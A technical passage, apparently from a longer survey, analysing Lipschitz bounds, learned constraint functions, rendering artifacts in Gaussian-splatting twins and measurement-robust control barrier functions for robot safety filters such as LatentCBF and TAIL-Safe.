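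Ahmed and Begum instead argue from the momentary scores. Small movements of the gripper change visibility, recognizability and graspability by bounded amounts, which they call a natural Lipschitz structure. This supports a bound on the combined score h, but Q also depends on what happens afterwards. Even h can jump, because the program sets graspability to zero whenever it completely fails to pick out the object. With a graspability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.7, one such frame lowers h by 0.63.

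### LatentCBF and the constraint function

The theorem for the reach-avoid value limits its steepness by that of r and c, so a steep constraint function can still allow a steep value. Nakamura and colleagues address this problem in LatentCBF, their barrier-style filter for the Skittles arm. They prove a bound for the discounted recursion that mixes the present constraint value into the score:

L_V ≤ L_l · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }

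Here L_V and L_l are the Lipschitz constants of the value function and the constraint function l, and γL_f must again be below 1. With γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, the fraction is 0.1 / 0.055, or about 1.8. If L_l is 2, then L_V is at most about 3.6.

The fraction comes from one step of the recursion. The current constraint value contributes at most (1 − γ)L_l to the slope, and the next state's value contributes at most γL_f · L_V. Setting L_V equal to the sum and solving for it gives the bound. The published proof assumes that L_V is finite, but one can prove this by starting from l and applying the recursion repeatedly.

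The bound is very sensitive to L_f when γ is close to 1. With the γ of 0.995 used to train LatentCBF, an L_f of 1.004 gives a factor of 4.9 and an L_f of 1.005 gives a factor of 200. Nakamura and colleagues do not measure L_f, and they acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in the latent space of a world model. Because the inequality is an upper bound, it proves only that a smooth constraint function is sufficient for a smooth value function under these conditions. Their conclusion that one is also necessary rests on their experiments.

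Constraint functions trained as classifiers are usually far from smooth. People can label an image as a spill or not a spill, but they cannot easily say how close the bag is to spilling. Training on such labels fixes the sign of the score but not how gradually it changes. The function must also be bounded, so it tends to stay close to one constant on safe inputs and another on failures, with a sudden change between them.

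The value function then saturates too. Suppose that l is 0.9 on all safe inputs. A car heading for an obstacle keeps a score of about 0.9 as long as it can still turn away, and then the score drops abruptly. A barrier filter that requires the next score to be at least 90% of the present one makes no correction until the drop, because every available action scores almost the same before then.

LatentCBF trains the constraint function on the same labels with three terms:

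loss = a · (average l on failures − average l on safe inputs) + b · average of (‖∇l‖ − β)² + c · sign penalty

The first term pushes the scores of safe inputs above those of failures. The second is a gradient penalty with a target slope of β, applied between safe and failed latent vectors. Adding a constant to l changes neither term, so the third penalises wrong signs to put zero at the edge of failure. β was 0.1 in simulation and 0.02 on the arm. With a slope of 0.1, a safe vector and a failed one that were 5 apart would differ in score by 0.5.

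LatentCBF also changes the value function's training data. Earlier training used only the fallback controller's cautious actions, so the data rarely included the actions the value function would later have to evaluate. LatentCBF takes half its training runs from the controller that performs the task. Without this mixture, the filter allowed erratic motions on the real arm, which spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

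In the simulated test, a car steered between two round obstacles using camera images. Over 100 runs, the gradient penalty cut the largest one-step change in l from an average of 1.2 to 0.17, while accuracy in recognising failures stayed about the same. The next table shows how much the filters changed the steering command when they intervened.

| Constraint function | Switching filter | Barrier filter | Reduction |
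|---|---|---|---|
| Without gradient penalty | 1.5 | 1.3 | 13% |
| With gradient penalty | 2.0 | 1.1 | 45% |

The 45% figure partly reflects a worse starting point, since the switching filter made larger corrections with the smoother function. In a direct comparison of the two barrier filters, the penalty reduced the average correction by about 15%, and collisions fell from 3% of runs to none.

The evidence from the arm is stronger. The barrier filter reached the 80% rate of safe, completed pickups described earlier only when it was trained with the gradient penalty. Without the penalty, its rate was 38%, no higher than that of the switching filter or the unfiltered controller.

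These results show that smoother constraint functions produce gentler and more useful interventions. LatentCBF was not designed to resist perception errors, and the experiments do not measure how the score changes when an image is altered. The figure of 0.17 is a change per time step along typical runs, not a Lipschitz constant, so it cannot be used to calculate a certified radius.

### Contact can make the value jump

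All these theorems assume a finite L_f. Contact can break that assumption. A gripper that closes 1 mm inside the edge of a bag may hold it while one that closes 1 mm outside may not, so two nearly equal states can lead to very different ones within a step or two. At such a point L_f is infinite, so no positive γ makes γL_f less than 1.

Discounting also removes less of this kind of jump. In the one-dimensional example, the jump vanished because the deciding event moved further and further into the future. If a grip holds or slips within ten steps, a γ of 0.95 leaves 60% of the jump in the score, and a γ of 0.99 leaves 90%.

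Banjanin and Burden (2017), in *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, simulated a two-legged robot whose controller changes the leg forces according to which feet touch the ground. If one foot leaves the ground first at takeoff, the force in the other leg changes suddenly and delays that leg's takeoff. The robot's final tilt therefore jumps as the initial tilt passes through the angle at which both feet leave together. When Banjanin and Burden found the best torque for every initial tilt, the optimal cost also jumped, although their cost function was smooth.

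Contact does not always have this effect. When the same robot landed, its final tilt had a kink but no jump, and a kink is compatible with a Lipschitz bound, as |x| shows. They explain that without dry friction, the cost is generally smooth when contacts begin and end at clearly different times. This exception is of little use for robots that grip objects, because gripping depends on friction. The number of smooth pieces also grows quickly as contacts repeat. Three nearly simultaneous contacts, repeated over four cycles, can produce up to 6⁴ = 1,296 pieces.

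A steep but continuous change causes similar trouble for learning. *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions* (Bianchini, Halm and colleagues, 2021) shows that methods trained on prediction error typically lack tight error bounds for the functions that arise when robots make and break contact.

### How wide the error must be

Suppose the true value is 0.6 while the gripper is on the bag and −0.4 once it is past the edge. Let x be the distance past the edge, in the scaled units of the network's input, so the value jumps down by 1 at x = 0. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of L = 2.5, its output can fall by 1 only over a distance of at least 1 / 2.5 = 0.4, so its scores must be wrong over a band at least 0.4 wide. In general, the minimum width is the size of the jump divided by L.

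Wrong scores need not have the wrong sign. If the ramp crosses zero exactly at the edge, every verdict is correct and only the margins are too small. The errors in the verdict depend on where the ramp lies:

| Position of the ramp | Score at the edge | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely on the safe side | −0.4 | Blocks safe inputs within 0.16 of the edge |
| Crosses zero at the edge | 0 | None |
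| Centred on the edge | 0.1 | Accepts unsafe inputs within 0.04 of the edge |
| Entirely on the unsafe side | 0.6 | Accepts unsafe inputs within 0.24 of the edge |

Ordinary training tends to produce the third row. If examples are spread evenly on both sides of the edge, the capped function with the smallest squared error equals 0.1 there, the average of 0.6 and −0.4. Because that value is positive, the network accepts some unsafe inputs. If the two values were 0.4 and −0.6, the average would be −0.1 and the network would block some safe inputs.

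TAIL-Safe's training targets can contain such a jump even after discounting. If a successful run and a failed run pass through almost the same input a hundred steps before the end, their targets can still differ by 0.73. Under a Lipschitz cap of 2.5, the band is then 0.29 wide.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) replaces a discontinuous value function with a family of Lipschitz functions that converge to it. Every continuous function is wrong by at least half the jump at points arbitrarily close to it, so the approximations cannot remove this error, only confine it to a narrower band by becoming steeper. A higher cap on the Lipschitz constant allows a narrower band, but it also shrinks the certified radius for any given score.

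### Putting the error on the cautious side

An overestimate can let a robot spill the bag, while an underestimate only interrupts its work. One can avoid overestimates altogether by replacing the true value V with

Q(x) = the smallest value, over all inputs y, of V(y) + L · ‖x − y‖

Choosing y = x shows that Q(x) is never above V(x). Moving x by some distance changes each candidate by at most L times that distance, so Q also satisfies the cap. In the bag example, this gives the first row of the table. An input 0.1 before the edge scores −0.4 + 2.5 × 0.1 = −0.15, so the filter blocks it even though the grip would hold. In total, the filter blocks a strip of safe inputs 0.16 wide, which is the depth of the unsafe value divided by L.

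The formula requires the true value, which is unknown for a bag of sweets, but simple changes move a learned function in the same direction. With the centred ramp, raising the filter's threshold from 0 to 0.1 moves the decision back to the edge. Penalising overestimates 2.25 times as heavily as underestimates during training has the same effect, again if the examples are evenly spread. A higher threshold or a heavier penalty puts the remaining error on the safe side, but neither gives a guarantee without a bound on the learning error.

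He and colleagues give a guarantee when such a bound exists. Suppose the learned score is never wrong by more than Δ, and that from every state in the safe set some action has a true score of at least λ. The filter accepts an action only if its learned score is at least λ − Δ. An action with a true score of at least λ always passes this test, so the filter always has an action to accept from any state in the safe set. Every action that passes has a true score of at least λ − 2Δ, which is not negative if λ is at least 2Δ.

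The method was tested on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, from 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set. A learned controller stayed within its limits from 64% of these states without a filter, 70% with an ordinary learned filter and 100% with the stricter one. A version with a more flexible network reached only 97%, because its search for a safe action did not always find the best solution.

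A uniform allowance works poorly when the true safety value jumps. In the bag example, any continuous score is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere, so λ would have to be at least 1, but no action scores above 0.6. He and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming continuous dynamics. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) handles contact by planning with a smoothed model and bounding the difference between its predictions and the true motion. The bound can vary with the contact forces, so it need not be equally large everywhere. The paper's theorem assumes that the contacts do not interact.

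For small systems, a computer can calculate cautious values directly. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, divide the state space into cells and compute lower and upper bounds on the reach-avoid value. For the lower bound, they take the constraint value at a cell's centre and subtract the constraint's Lipschitz constant times the cell's radius. They do the same for the reward, and assume that each action leads to the worst cell it could reach. A positive lower bound proves that the robot can reach the target safely from anywhere in the cell.

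This method needs Lipschitz dynamics but not a Lipschitz value function, and it works without discounting. A jump in the value leaves a strip of undecided cells, which the program splits to narrow the strip. Tabbara and colleagues tested the method on systems with up to five state variables. With only ten divisions per variable, a grid over TAIL-Safe's 157 inputs would have 10¹⁵⁷ cells.

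## From errors in the image to errors in the input

A rendering artifact is an error in an image, and it reaches Q only through the encoder E. Let L_E be an upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant and L_Q the bound on Q. For a true image I and a faulty one I′, with the action and the arm's pose unchanged,

|Q(E(I′)) − Q(E(I))| ≤ L_Q · L_E · ‖I′ − I‖

Suppose a false highlight changes the image by a Euclidean length of 0.5, and L_Q is 2.5. If L_E is 0.2, the score changes by at most 0.25. If L_E is 20, the bound is 25, which is useless for a score between −1 and 1.

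TAIL-Safe uses the imitation policy's encoder, and none of the training settings Ahmed and Begum list for that policy caps the encoder's slope.

The same list shows that the encoder's input is a point cloud rather than a flat image. It has 8,192 points with six numbers each, presumably position and colour, and the encoder reduces them to 64 numbers. The policy takes two observations at a time, which would account for the 128 visual features. The encoder also uses layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. When the entries are nearly equal, this division magnifies small differences. Most software adds a small constant ε to the variance to prevent division by zero, and the steepest slope is then 1/√ε. For a typical ε of 0.00001 that is 316, and two such layers in a row would multiply a product bound by 100,000.

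Some errors are smaller when measured in a point cloud. If 300 of the points lie on a candy and the twin draws it 5 mm out of place, the input changes by 0.005 × √300, or about 0.087 m. With a score of 0.29 and an L_Q of 2.5, the tolerable feature change is 0.116, so an encoder constant of up to 1.3 per metre would be low enough. A highlight that changes all three colour values of 30 points by 0.5 changes the input by 4.7, and the encoder constant would have to be below 0.025.

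### The companion paper's Lipschitz assumption

*To Do or Not to Do*, the earlier paper from the same group, at least states an assumption about its encoder. Ahmed and colleagues score each pose x of the gripper by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1:

h(x) = visibility(x) · recognizability(x)

Both resemble TAIL-Safe's scores of the same names. For recognizability, a program renders the view from pose x in a Gaussian-splatting scene, and the policy's frozen encoder, a ResNet-18 network, turns the render into a vector z of 512 features. The program compares z with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features from the demonstrations:

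D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

recognizability = exp(−D²/2)

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to how much the demonstrations vary in that direction. A view's score is 1 at distance 0 and 0.14 at distance 2.

To show that h is Lipschitz, they use a product rule. If visibility never exceeds M₁ and has constant L₁, and recognizability never exceeds M₂ and has constant L₂, then h has a constant of at most

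L_h = M₁L₂ + M₂L₁

The rule is correct. Both scores are at most 1 here, so L_h is at most L₁ + L₂. But L₂ depends on the encoder, and the proof assumes that the features change by at most L_z times the change in pose. The paper gives no value for L_z.

A value for L_z would not settle the size of L₂ either. The steepest slope of exp(−D²/2) is 0.607, at D = 1, and D can change by 1/√λ per unit of feature change, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Therefore

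L₂ ≤ 0.607 · L_z / √λ

If L_z = 2 per metre and L₁ = 4 per metre, then with λ = 0.01, L₂ is about 12 and L_h about 16, so a score of 0.5 has a certified radius of 3 cm. With λ = 0.000001, L₂ is about 1,210 and the radius shrinks to 0.4 mm. Very small eigenvalues are likely with 512 features, because neighbouring frames of a demonstration look almost the same and the features barely vary in many directions.

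TAIL-Safe reduces this problem by keeping only the directions that together explain 95% of the variance. If the total variance is T, the smallest eigenvalue λ it keeps is at least 0.05·T/128, so 1/√λ is at most 51/√T. However, Q depends on all 128 features, so an artifact that shifts them along a discarded direction leaves recognizability unchanged but can still change Q.

The visibility score is discontinuous because the program sets it to zero as soon as the target leaves the frame. If the score's spread parameter equals half the image width, visibility drops from 0.37 to zero at the middle of the left or right edge. Ahmed and colleagues call the function piecewise Lipschitz, but the product rule requires it to be Lipschitz everywhere.

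More importantly, the assumption limits only how far the features move when the gripper moves. An artifact changes the image while the gripper stays where it is, so a bound per metre of gripper motion does not limit how far the artifact moves the features.

On a real candy-sorting task, two diffusion policies succeeded in 50–70% of runs on their own and in 82–87% with a recovery controller based on h. Those trials did not measure L_z or the effect of rendering faults.

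### Artifacts in splatted scenes

Steiner, Köhler and colleagues, in *AAA-Gaussians*, trace several common artifacts to shortcuts in the standard renderer.

Popping is a sudden change of colour as the camera turns. The renderer sorts ellipsoids by the depth of their centres, once for the whole image, and a tiny rotation can reverse the order of two of them. Suppose a white ellipsoid of opacity 0.6 lies just in front of a black one of opacity 0.5, on a black background. The pixel's brightness is 0.6. After the swap, the black ellipsoid blocks half the light and the brightness drops to 0.3. The drop is the same however small the rotation is, so the standard renderer has no Lipschitz constant with respect to camera pose. The assumption in *To Do or Not to Do* can therefore fail even with a smooth encoder.

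Aliasing appears when the camera is much closer to the scene, or much farther away, than the cameras that took the photographs. Ellipsoids become too thin or too small for the pixel grid, and fine detail flickers. Distortion appears because the renderer flattens each ellipsoid onto the image plane with an approximation that gets worse towards the edges of a wide view, where it produces cloud-like smears. Ellipsoids can also pop in at the image border, because some renderers discard any ellipsoid whose centre is behind the camera, even if part of it should be visible. A wrist camera that moves from half a metre to a few centimetres away is prone to aliasing and pop-in.

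Other faults come from the reconstruction. Floating blobs are stray ellipsoids in empty space, usually where too few photographs showed it was empty. False highlights arise because each ellipsoid's colour can vary with viewing direction, so the optimiser can store a lamp's reflection as part of the object. When a live twin rotates the object by 30°, the reflection may turn with it, although the lamp has not moved. Pose drift is a difference between an object's position in the twin and its real position.

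Image-quality scores can hide many of these faults. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared error over all pixels. On ordinary test views, the methods that Steiner and colleagues compared scored between 23 and 30.5 decibels (dB). When they switched off their own method's corrections for popping, aliasing or distortion, its scores changed by about half a decibel at most, and sometimes improved. Larger differences appeared in unusual views. When they widened the field of view threefold, the original splatting method fell from 29.5 to 26.2 dB on one set of scenes, and a popular variant fell from 29.7 to 18.3 dB.

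Colour errors that look minor can change how a robot behaves. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, built a Gaussian splatting simulator from phone scans, whose colours differ slightly from those of the robot's own cameras. They ran the same policies in simulation and on a real arm. For a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.529 before they corrected the colours and 0.915 after. In the uncorrected renders, the policy pushed the block differently. The exact figures are uncertain because each policy version had only 16 trials on that task, but the correlation was also lower without colour correction on the other two tasks.

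### Pixel distance is a poor measure of harm

PSNR converts directly into the Euclidean distance that a Lipschitz bound needs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 30 dB means an average squared error of 0.001, or a typical error of 0.032 per value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is 388. The distance between the render and the true image is therefore

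0.0316 × 388 ≈ 12.3

If a safety function took pixels as input and had a Lipschitz constant of 2.5, the bound would allow its score to change by up to 2.5 × 12.3, or about 31, although the whole range of scores is only 2.

Better rendering would not fix this. Protecting a score of 0.29 would require a distance below 0.116 (about 70 dB), but rounding each pixel value to one of 256 levels, as ordinary image files do, already produces a distance of 0.44.

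The next table compares different kinds of error in such an image, using illustrative sizes. The candy is 20 pixels wide and differs from the tabletop by 0.3 in each colour value. At a distance of 30 cm, with a 60° field of view, a 5 mm drift moves it by about three pixels.

| Error in the image | Largest change in a value | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 256 levels | 0.002 | 0.44 |
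| Candy drawn 5 mm off | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Every value too bright by 0.02 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| False highlight, 10 × 10 pixels, 0.5 too bright | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| Candy missing | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| 30 dB error, spread evenly | 0.03 | 12.3 |
| Whole image shifted by one pixel, neighbouring values 0.05 apart | 0.05 | 19.4 |

In Euclidean distance, a one-pixel shift of the image is nearly twice as large an error as a missing candy, even though the shift is harmless to almost any task and the missing candy makes this one impossible. The maximum norm ranks the two errors more sensibly, but it cannot distinguish a candy that is 5 mm out of place from one that is absent.

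A render that left out the candy would score 31.4 dB, better than the 30 dB render in the example, so a certificate cannot rely on pixel distance alone. Suppose a safety function gives +0.3 when the candy is there and −0.3 when it is not. The two images are 10.4 apart in pixel distance, so the function's Lipschitz constant with respect to pixels must be at least 0.6 / 10.4, or 0.058. The bound on the change in the safety score is then at least 1.1 for a one-pixel shift and at least 0.7 for a 30 dB render. A lower constant would reduce the effect of these errors on the score, but the function could no longer distinguish images with the candy from images without it.

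In practice, a good encoder responds strongly to objects and weakly to shifts and slight colour changes. A single Lipschitz constant doesn't capture this difference, because it reflects only the encoder's most sensitive direction. An artifact's effect depends on its direction as well as its size, so one has to measure that effect in the encoder's features.

### What is known about encoder constants

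For ordinary image networks, proved Lipschitz bounds are often very large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compares two small image classifiers that were both 45% accurate at sorting photographs into ten categories. Ordinary training gave a bound of 7,619, and a method that limits the weight matrices throughout training gave 15.2. These bounds use root-mean-square norms and correspond to about 435 and 0.87 in Euclidean norms. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when the researchers altered the images to fool it.

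Even an encoder constant of 0.87 is too high for the rendering example. With L_Q = 2.5 and an image error of 12.3, it allows the score to change by up to 27. To protect a score of 0.29, the encoder's constant would have to be below 0.0095. The largest certified image networks, such as LipNeXt, would help little, because their constant of 1 allows the score to change by up to 31.

Transformers are harder still, because their dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. A case with three one-number inputs shows how fast its slope can grow. Let the inputs be 0, a and −a, and let the attention weights depend directly on products of the inputs, without learned matrices. The output at the first position is 0, and its slope with respect to the first input is

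1/3 + 2a²/3

For a = 1 the slope is 1, and for a = 10 it is 67. Pixel values are bounded, so a transformer that takes images as input can still have a finite Lipschitz constant on the images that can occur, but this constant may be very large.

Newhouse and colleagues trained language models, not image encoders, with a modified attention step, no layer normalization and every weight matrix kept within a set norm. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted the next piece of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they relaxed the limits until the accuracy matched that of the unconstrained model, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

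The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is so large mainly because product bounds are loose. On one large batch of text, the largest value inside the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. The constrained model was probably much less sensitive than the bound allows, but a certificate has to use the bound.

### Proving limits on the rendered image

The other factor in the product is the image error. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds every pixel of a splatted image when the camera's pose is uncertain. Given a range of poses, the program computes a lower and an upper bound for each colour of each pixel, and every image the renderer could produce from that range lies within these bounds.

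The program follows the renderer step by step. It encloses each continuous operation, such as moving an ellipsoid into the camera's coordinates, between two piecewise linear functions. Sorting by depth is more difficult, because an uncertain pose allows several orders. If the program allowed for every order at once, it could count several ellipsoids as the front one and add up too much colour. Li and colleagues therefore replace the sort with pairwise comparisons of whether one ellipsoid is behind the other. This gives the same result for a known pose and tighter bounds for an uncertain one. In a test with three ellipsoids, sorting gave an upper bound of 0.653 for one pixel's red value, and pairwise comparison gave 0.575. The highest value in random samples was 0.574.

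Larger scenes gave much looser limits. The gap in the next table is the Euclidean distance between a pixel's brightest and darkest possible colours, averaged over the image. The largest possible gap is 1.73.

| Scene and camera uncertainty | Image size | Time | Proved gap | Gap in random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer, position ±0.1 | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Garden, position ±0.05 on one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
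| Tree stump, position ±0.002 | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport, rotation ±0.001 on one axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The stump has the tightest limits, but an average gap of 0.12 over 40,000 pixels still amounts to a Euclidean distance of at least 24. Multiplying that distance by any realistic encoder constant gives a useless bound. Passing the pixel limits through the encoder and Q with the same kind of linear bounds would be better than using Lipschitz constants, because it would give a lowest possible score directly. The run times restrict this method to checks before deployment, since TAIL-Safe has 50 milliseconds per decision.

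The theorem covers uncertain scenes as well as uncertain cameras. Someone could test TAIL-Safe's claim about pose drift with a proof by letting a candy's ellipsoids move by up to 5 mm. The method can bound a false highlight or a wrong colour in the same way only if someone already knows how wrong the stored colours may be. It describes what the renderer can output but doesn't measure how far that output is from a photograph.

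### Measuring the error and extending it between data points

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, avoid most of the difficulty with pixels by measuring errors at the perception network's output. Their network estimates part of a robot's state, such as a car's position and heading, from an image. They split its error into two parts:

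total error ≤ L · (sensor noise) + (learning error)

The first part is what noise in the image adds, and L is the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the image. The second part is the error that the network makes on a clean image. At each training point x_i they know the true state, so they can measure the learning error ε_i there. Between training points they assume that the error changes by at most L_p per unit of distance. The learning error at any x is then at most

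the smallest value, over all i, of ε_i + L_p · ‖x − x_i‖

For example, if the measured error is 0.005 at a training point 0.1 from x and L_p is 0.024, the error at x is at most 0.0074.

A variant covers a whole region by adding L_p · R to the largest error measured there, where R is the radius of the largest ball that contains no training point. For a simulated car with 250,000 training images, Chou and colleagues estimated L_p as 0.024 and R as 0.69, so they added 0.017. They also estimated L as 0.05 and assumed sensor noise of length at most 0.25, which adds another 0.0125. An L of 0.05 is low for an image network, but with L_Q = 2.5, a rendering error of 12.3 could still change a score by 1.5.

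These limits are not proven, because Chou and colleagues estimate the constants from samples. Their statistical method extrapolates from the largest ratios found to a value that should exceed the true constant with a chosen probability. That probability is exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity. If three independent estimates are each high enough with 99% probability, the probability that all three are high enough is about 97%.

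The limits also hold only near the training data, in a region called the trusted domain. In 150 simulated car runs that stayed inside the domain, the estimation error never exceeded its limit. With a planner that did not account for the domain, the error exceeded the limit in 101 of 150 runs. In an experiment with a robot arm, the held object left the camera's view outside the domain, and the perception error rose sharply.

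The same approach could supply the number that TAIL-Safe lacks. One would place the candy at known positions, take a real image and a render at each, and pass both through the encoder. The distance between the two feature vectors is the error δ used in Q's certificate, so no Lipschitz constant for the encoder is needed. Suppose δ is 0.02 at a measured position and changes by at most 1 per metre. At a position 1 cm away, δ is then at most 0.03, and a score above 0.075 (2.5 × 0.03) keeps its sign.

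A grid over TAIL-Safe's range of object positions, with steps of 1 cm and 10°, has 11 × 11 × 7 = 847 points, which is manageable for a fixed camera. With a wrist camera, the grid would have up to six more dimensions, so measurements would probably have to stay close to the arm's normal paths. The measurements would also apply only to the lighting and clutter present when they were taken.

### Steps that can jump

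Extending an error from data points to the points between them works only if the error changes gradually. Popping breaks this assumption on a small scale, and object tracking can break it on a large scale.

TAIL-Safe tracks objects with two large pretrained networks. SAM 2 segments the image, and DINOv2 produces descriptors, feature vectors that help match an object in the current image with the same object in the twin. Matching chooses the most similar candidate, and this choice has no Lipschitz constant. If the correct candy has a similarity of 0.801 and its neighbour 0.799, a change of 0.003 in one similarity can reverse the choice, and the twin then draws the target at the neighbour's position.

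Segmentation also makes a yes-or-no decision for each pixel. One wrong pixel at the edge of a mask barely changes the object's estimated position, but if the whole mask disappears, there is nothing to estimate the position from. The controller runs twice as often as perception, so each bad frame affects about two control decisions.

A protected run on the real arm lasted about four seconds, or roughly 40 perception frames. If each frame had an independent 2% chance of a segmentation failure (the upper limit of the rate given earlier), about 55% of runs would contain at least one. Failures more often come in bursts, for example when the gripper covers the object, so they would affect fewer runs but last longer each time.

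## Controllers that allow for perception error

A perception error can leave the safety score unchanged and still lead the filter to pass a dangerous action. Suppose a robot must stay between walls at x = −1 and x = 1, and its safety function is h(x) = 1 − x². The robot is at x = 0.5, but the perception system reports x = −0.5. Both positions score 0.75, so the score is correct despite the perception error. The controller proposes moving right at 2 units per second. A barrier filter passes the action because it computes from the reported position that the score will rise. The true score falls, and the robot hits the right-hand wall a quarter of a second later, when the reported position is only x = 0.

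The filter went wrong because it also uses the score's rate of change. That rate depends on the gradient of h, which points to the right at −0.5 and to the left at 0.5. A Lipschitz bound on h limits errors in the score but not in the direction of the gradient.

The same faulty image also reaches the controller that proposes the actions. TAIL-Safe's policy, for example, would reach for a candy where it appears in the twin. Q's forecast assumes that the policy will keep acting as it did in training, so if an artifact persists, the policy's later actions may differ from those the forecast assumes. A barrier filter is less exposed to such changes in the policy's behavior because it checks every proposed action against the same condition, regardless of its source. But the condition must hold at the true state, and the filter can check it using only the estimated state.

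### The measurement-robust condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a condition on the estimate that implies the ordinary barrier condition at the true state. It applies to systems whose motion has the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u

Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the action. The function f describes how the state changes without any action, and g describes what the action adds. The score then changes at the rate

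ḣ = Lfh(x) + Lgh(x)·u

where Lfh is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and Lgh is the gradient multiplied by g. (The L in these two names stands for "Lie derivative" and has nothing to do with Lipschitz constants.) An ordinary barrier filter requires Lfh(x) + Lgh(x)·u + α(h(x)) to be at least zero. If the estimate x̂ may be wrong by up to ε, the measurement-robust filter requires

Lfh(x̂) + Lgh(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε · (L_Lfh + L_αh + L_Lgh·‖u‖)

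The penalty on the right contains three Lipschitz constants:

- L_Lfh limits how fast the score's drift without action changes from one state to another.
- L_αh does the same for α(h(x)), the rate at which the score may fall.
- L_Lgh limits how fast the effect of an action changes. It is multiplied by the size of the action, ‖u‖, because a strong action does more harm if its effect differs from the expected one.

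If some action satisfies this condition strictly for every measurement that can occur in the safe set, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function.

The proof compares the left-hand side at the estimate with its value at the true state, for the same action. The two states are at most ε apart, so each of the three terms differs by at most its Lipschitz constant times ε, and the total difference is at most the penalty. An action that satisfies the penalized condition at the estimate therefore satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at the true state, and by the standard theorem the system stays in the safe set. The tightened threshold on Q follows from the same reasoning, applied to one quantity instead of three.

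Capping the Lipschitz constant of h bounds only L_αh. If the cap is 2.5 and α(h) = 4h, L_αh is at most 10. The other two constants also depend on how fast the gradient of h changes, which the cap does not limit. L_Lgh is usually infinite for a ReLU network. It is finite for a Softplus network, but computing it is a separate step that also requires f and g.

Dean and colleagues also assume that the sensor has no random noise and that each measurement determines the state uniquely. The bag of Skittles violates the second assumption, because the same image fits many arrangements of the sweets inside. The theorem takes the Lipschitz constants over the safe set only, but an estimate can lie slightly outside that set, so strictly the constants have to hold there as well.

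### A scalar example

Let ẋ = u, h(x) = x and α(h) = h. The robot must then keep x at or above zero and may approach zero no faster than speed x. Here Lfh is 0 and Lgh is 1 everywhere, so their Lipschitz constants are zero, and L_αh, the Lipschitz constant of α(h(x)), is 1.

With an estimate of 0.5, the ordinary filter requires u + 0.5 ≥ 0, so u can go down to −0.5. With ε = 0.2, the robust filter requires u + 0.5 ≥ 0.2, so u can go down only to −0.3. The true state lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The barrier condition allows u down to −0.3 at 0.3 and down to −0.7 at 0.7, so u = −0.3 satisfies it for every state consistent with the estimate.

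The difference matters if the error persists. Suppose the robot starts at 0.3, the estimate is always 0.2 too high, and the controller always moves the robot left as fast as the filter allows. Under the ordinary filter, the robot moves toward −0.2 and crosses zero after 0.9 seconds. Under the robust filter, its velocity is exactly −x, so it slows as it nears zero and never crosses.

### How much error the condition can tolerate

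The penalty can become so large that no action satisfies the condition. In the corridor from the start of this section, with α(h) = h, L_αh and L_Lgh are both 2. At the estimate of −0.5 with ε = 1, the condition becomes u + 0.75 ≥ 2 + 2|u|, which is false for every u. Standing still (u = 0) is safe anywhere between the walls, but it fails the condition because the Lipschitz penalty is too coarse.

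Dean and colleagues prove that a suitable action exists whenever the error bound at each true state x in the safe set satisfies

ε(x) < max{ ‖Lgh(x)‖ / (2·L_Lgh), (Lfh(x) + α(h(x))) / (2·(L_Lfh + L_αh)) }

The condition can be met if either term exceeds ε. If the first does, a stronger push towards safety gains more than it adds to the penalty, so a strong enough push always satisfies the condition. If the second does, the condition holds with no action.

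The factor of 2 arises because the error counts twice. Before the robot runs, an engineer can check true states but does not know which estimates the perception system will produce. An estimate can be ε away from the true state, where the terms may be less favourable, and the filter then has to allow for every state within ε of that estimate. In the corridor, the right-hand side is smallest at a distance of 0.41 from the centre, where it equals about 0.21, so the theorem covers errors below 0.21. If the engineer could check the estimates directly, the limit would be 0.41.

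The theorem also assumes that actions can be as strong as necessary. At the estimate of −0.5, an ε of 0.45 requires a speed of at least 1.5 to the right, and an ε of 0.49 requires at least 11.5, which a real motor may not reach. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles limited actions by defining a smaller safe set for the estimate. If the estimate is in that set, the true state is safe and a safe action exists within the limits.

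One can also read the inequality as an instruction for collecting training data. Under a simple model of learning, the perception error at a state is at most

Lγ + σ / √n

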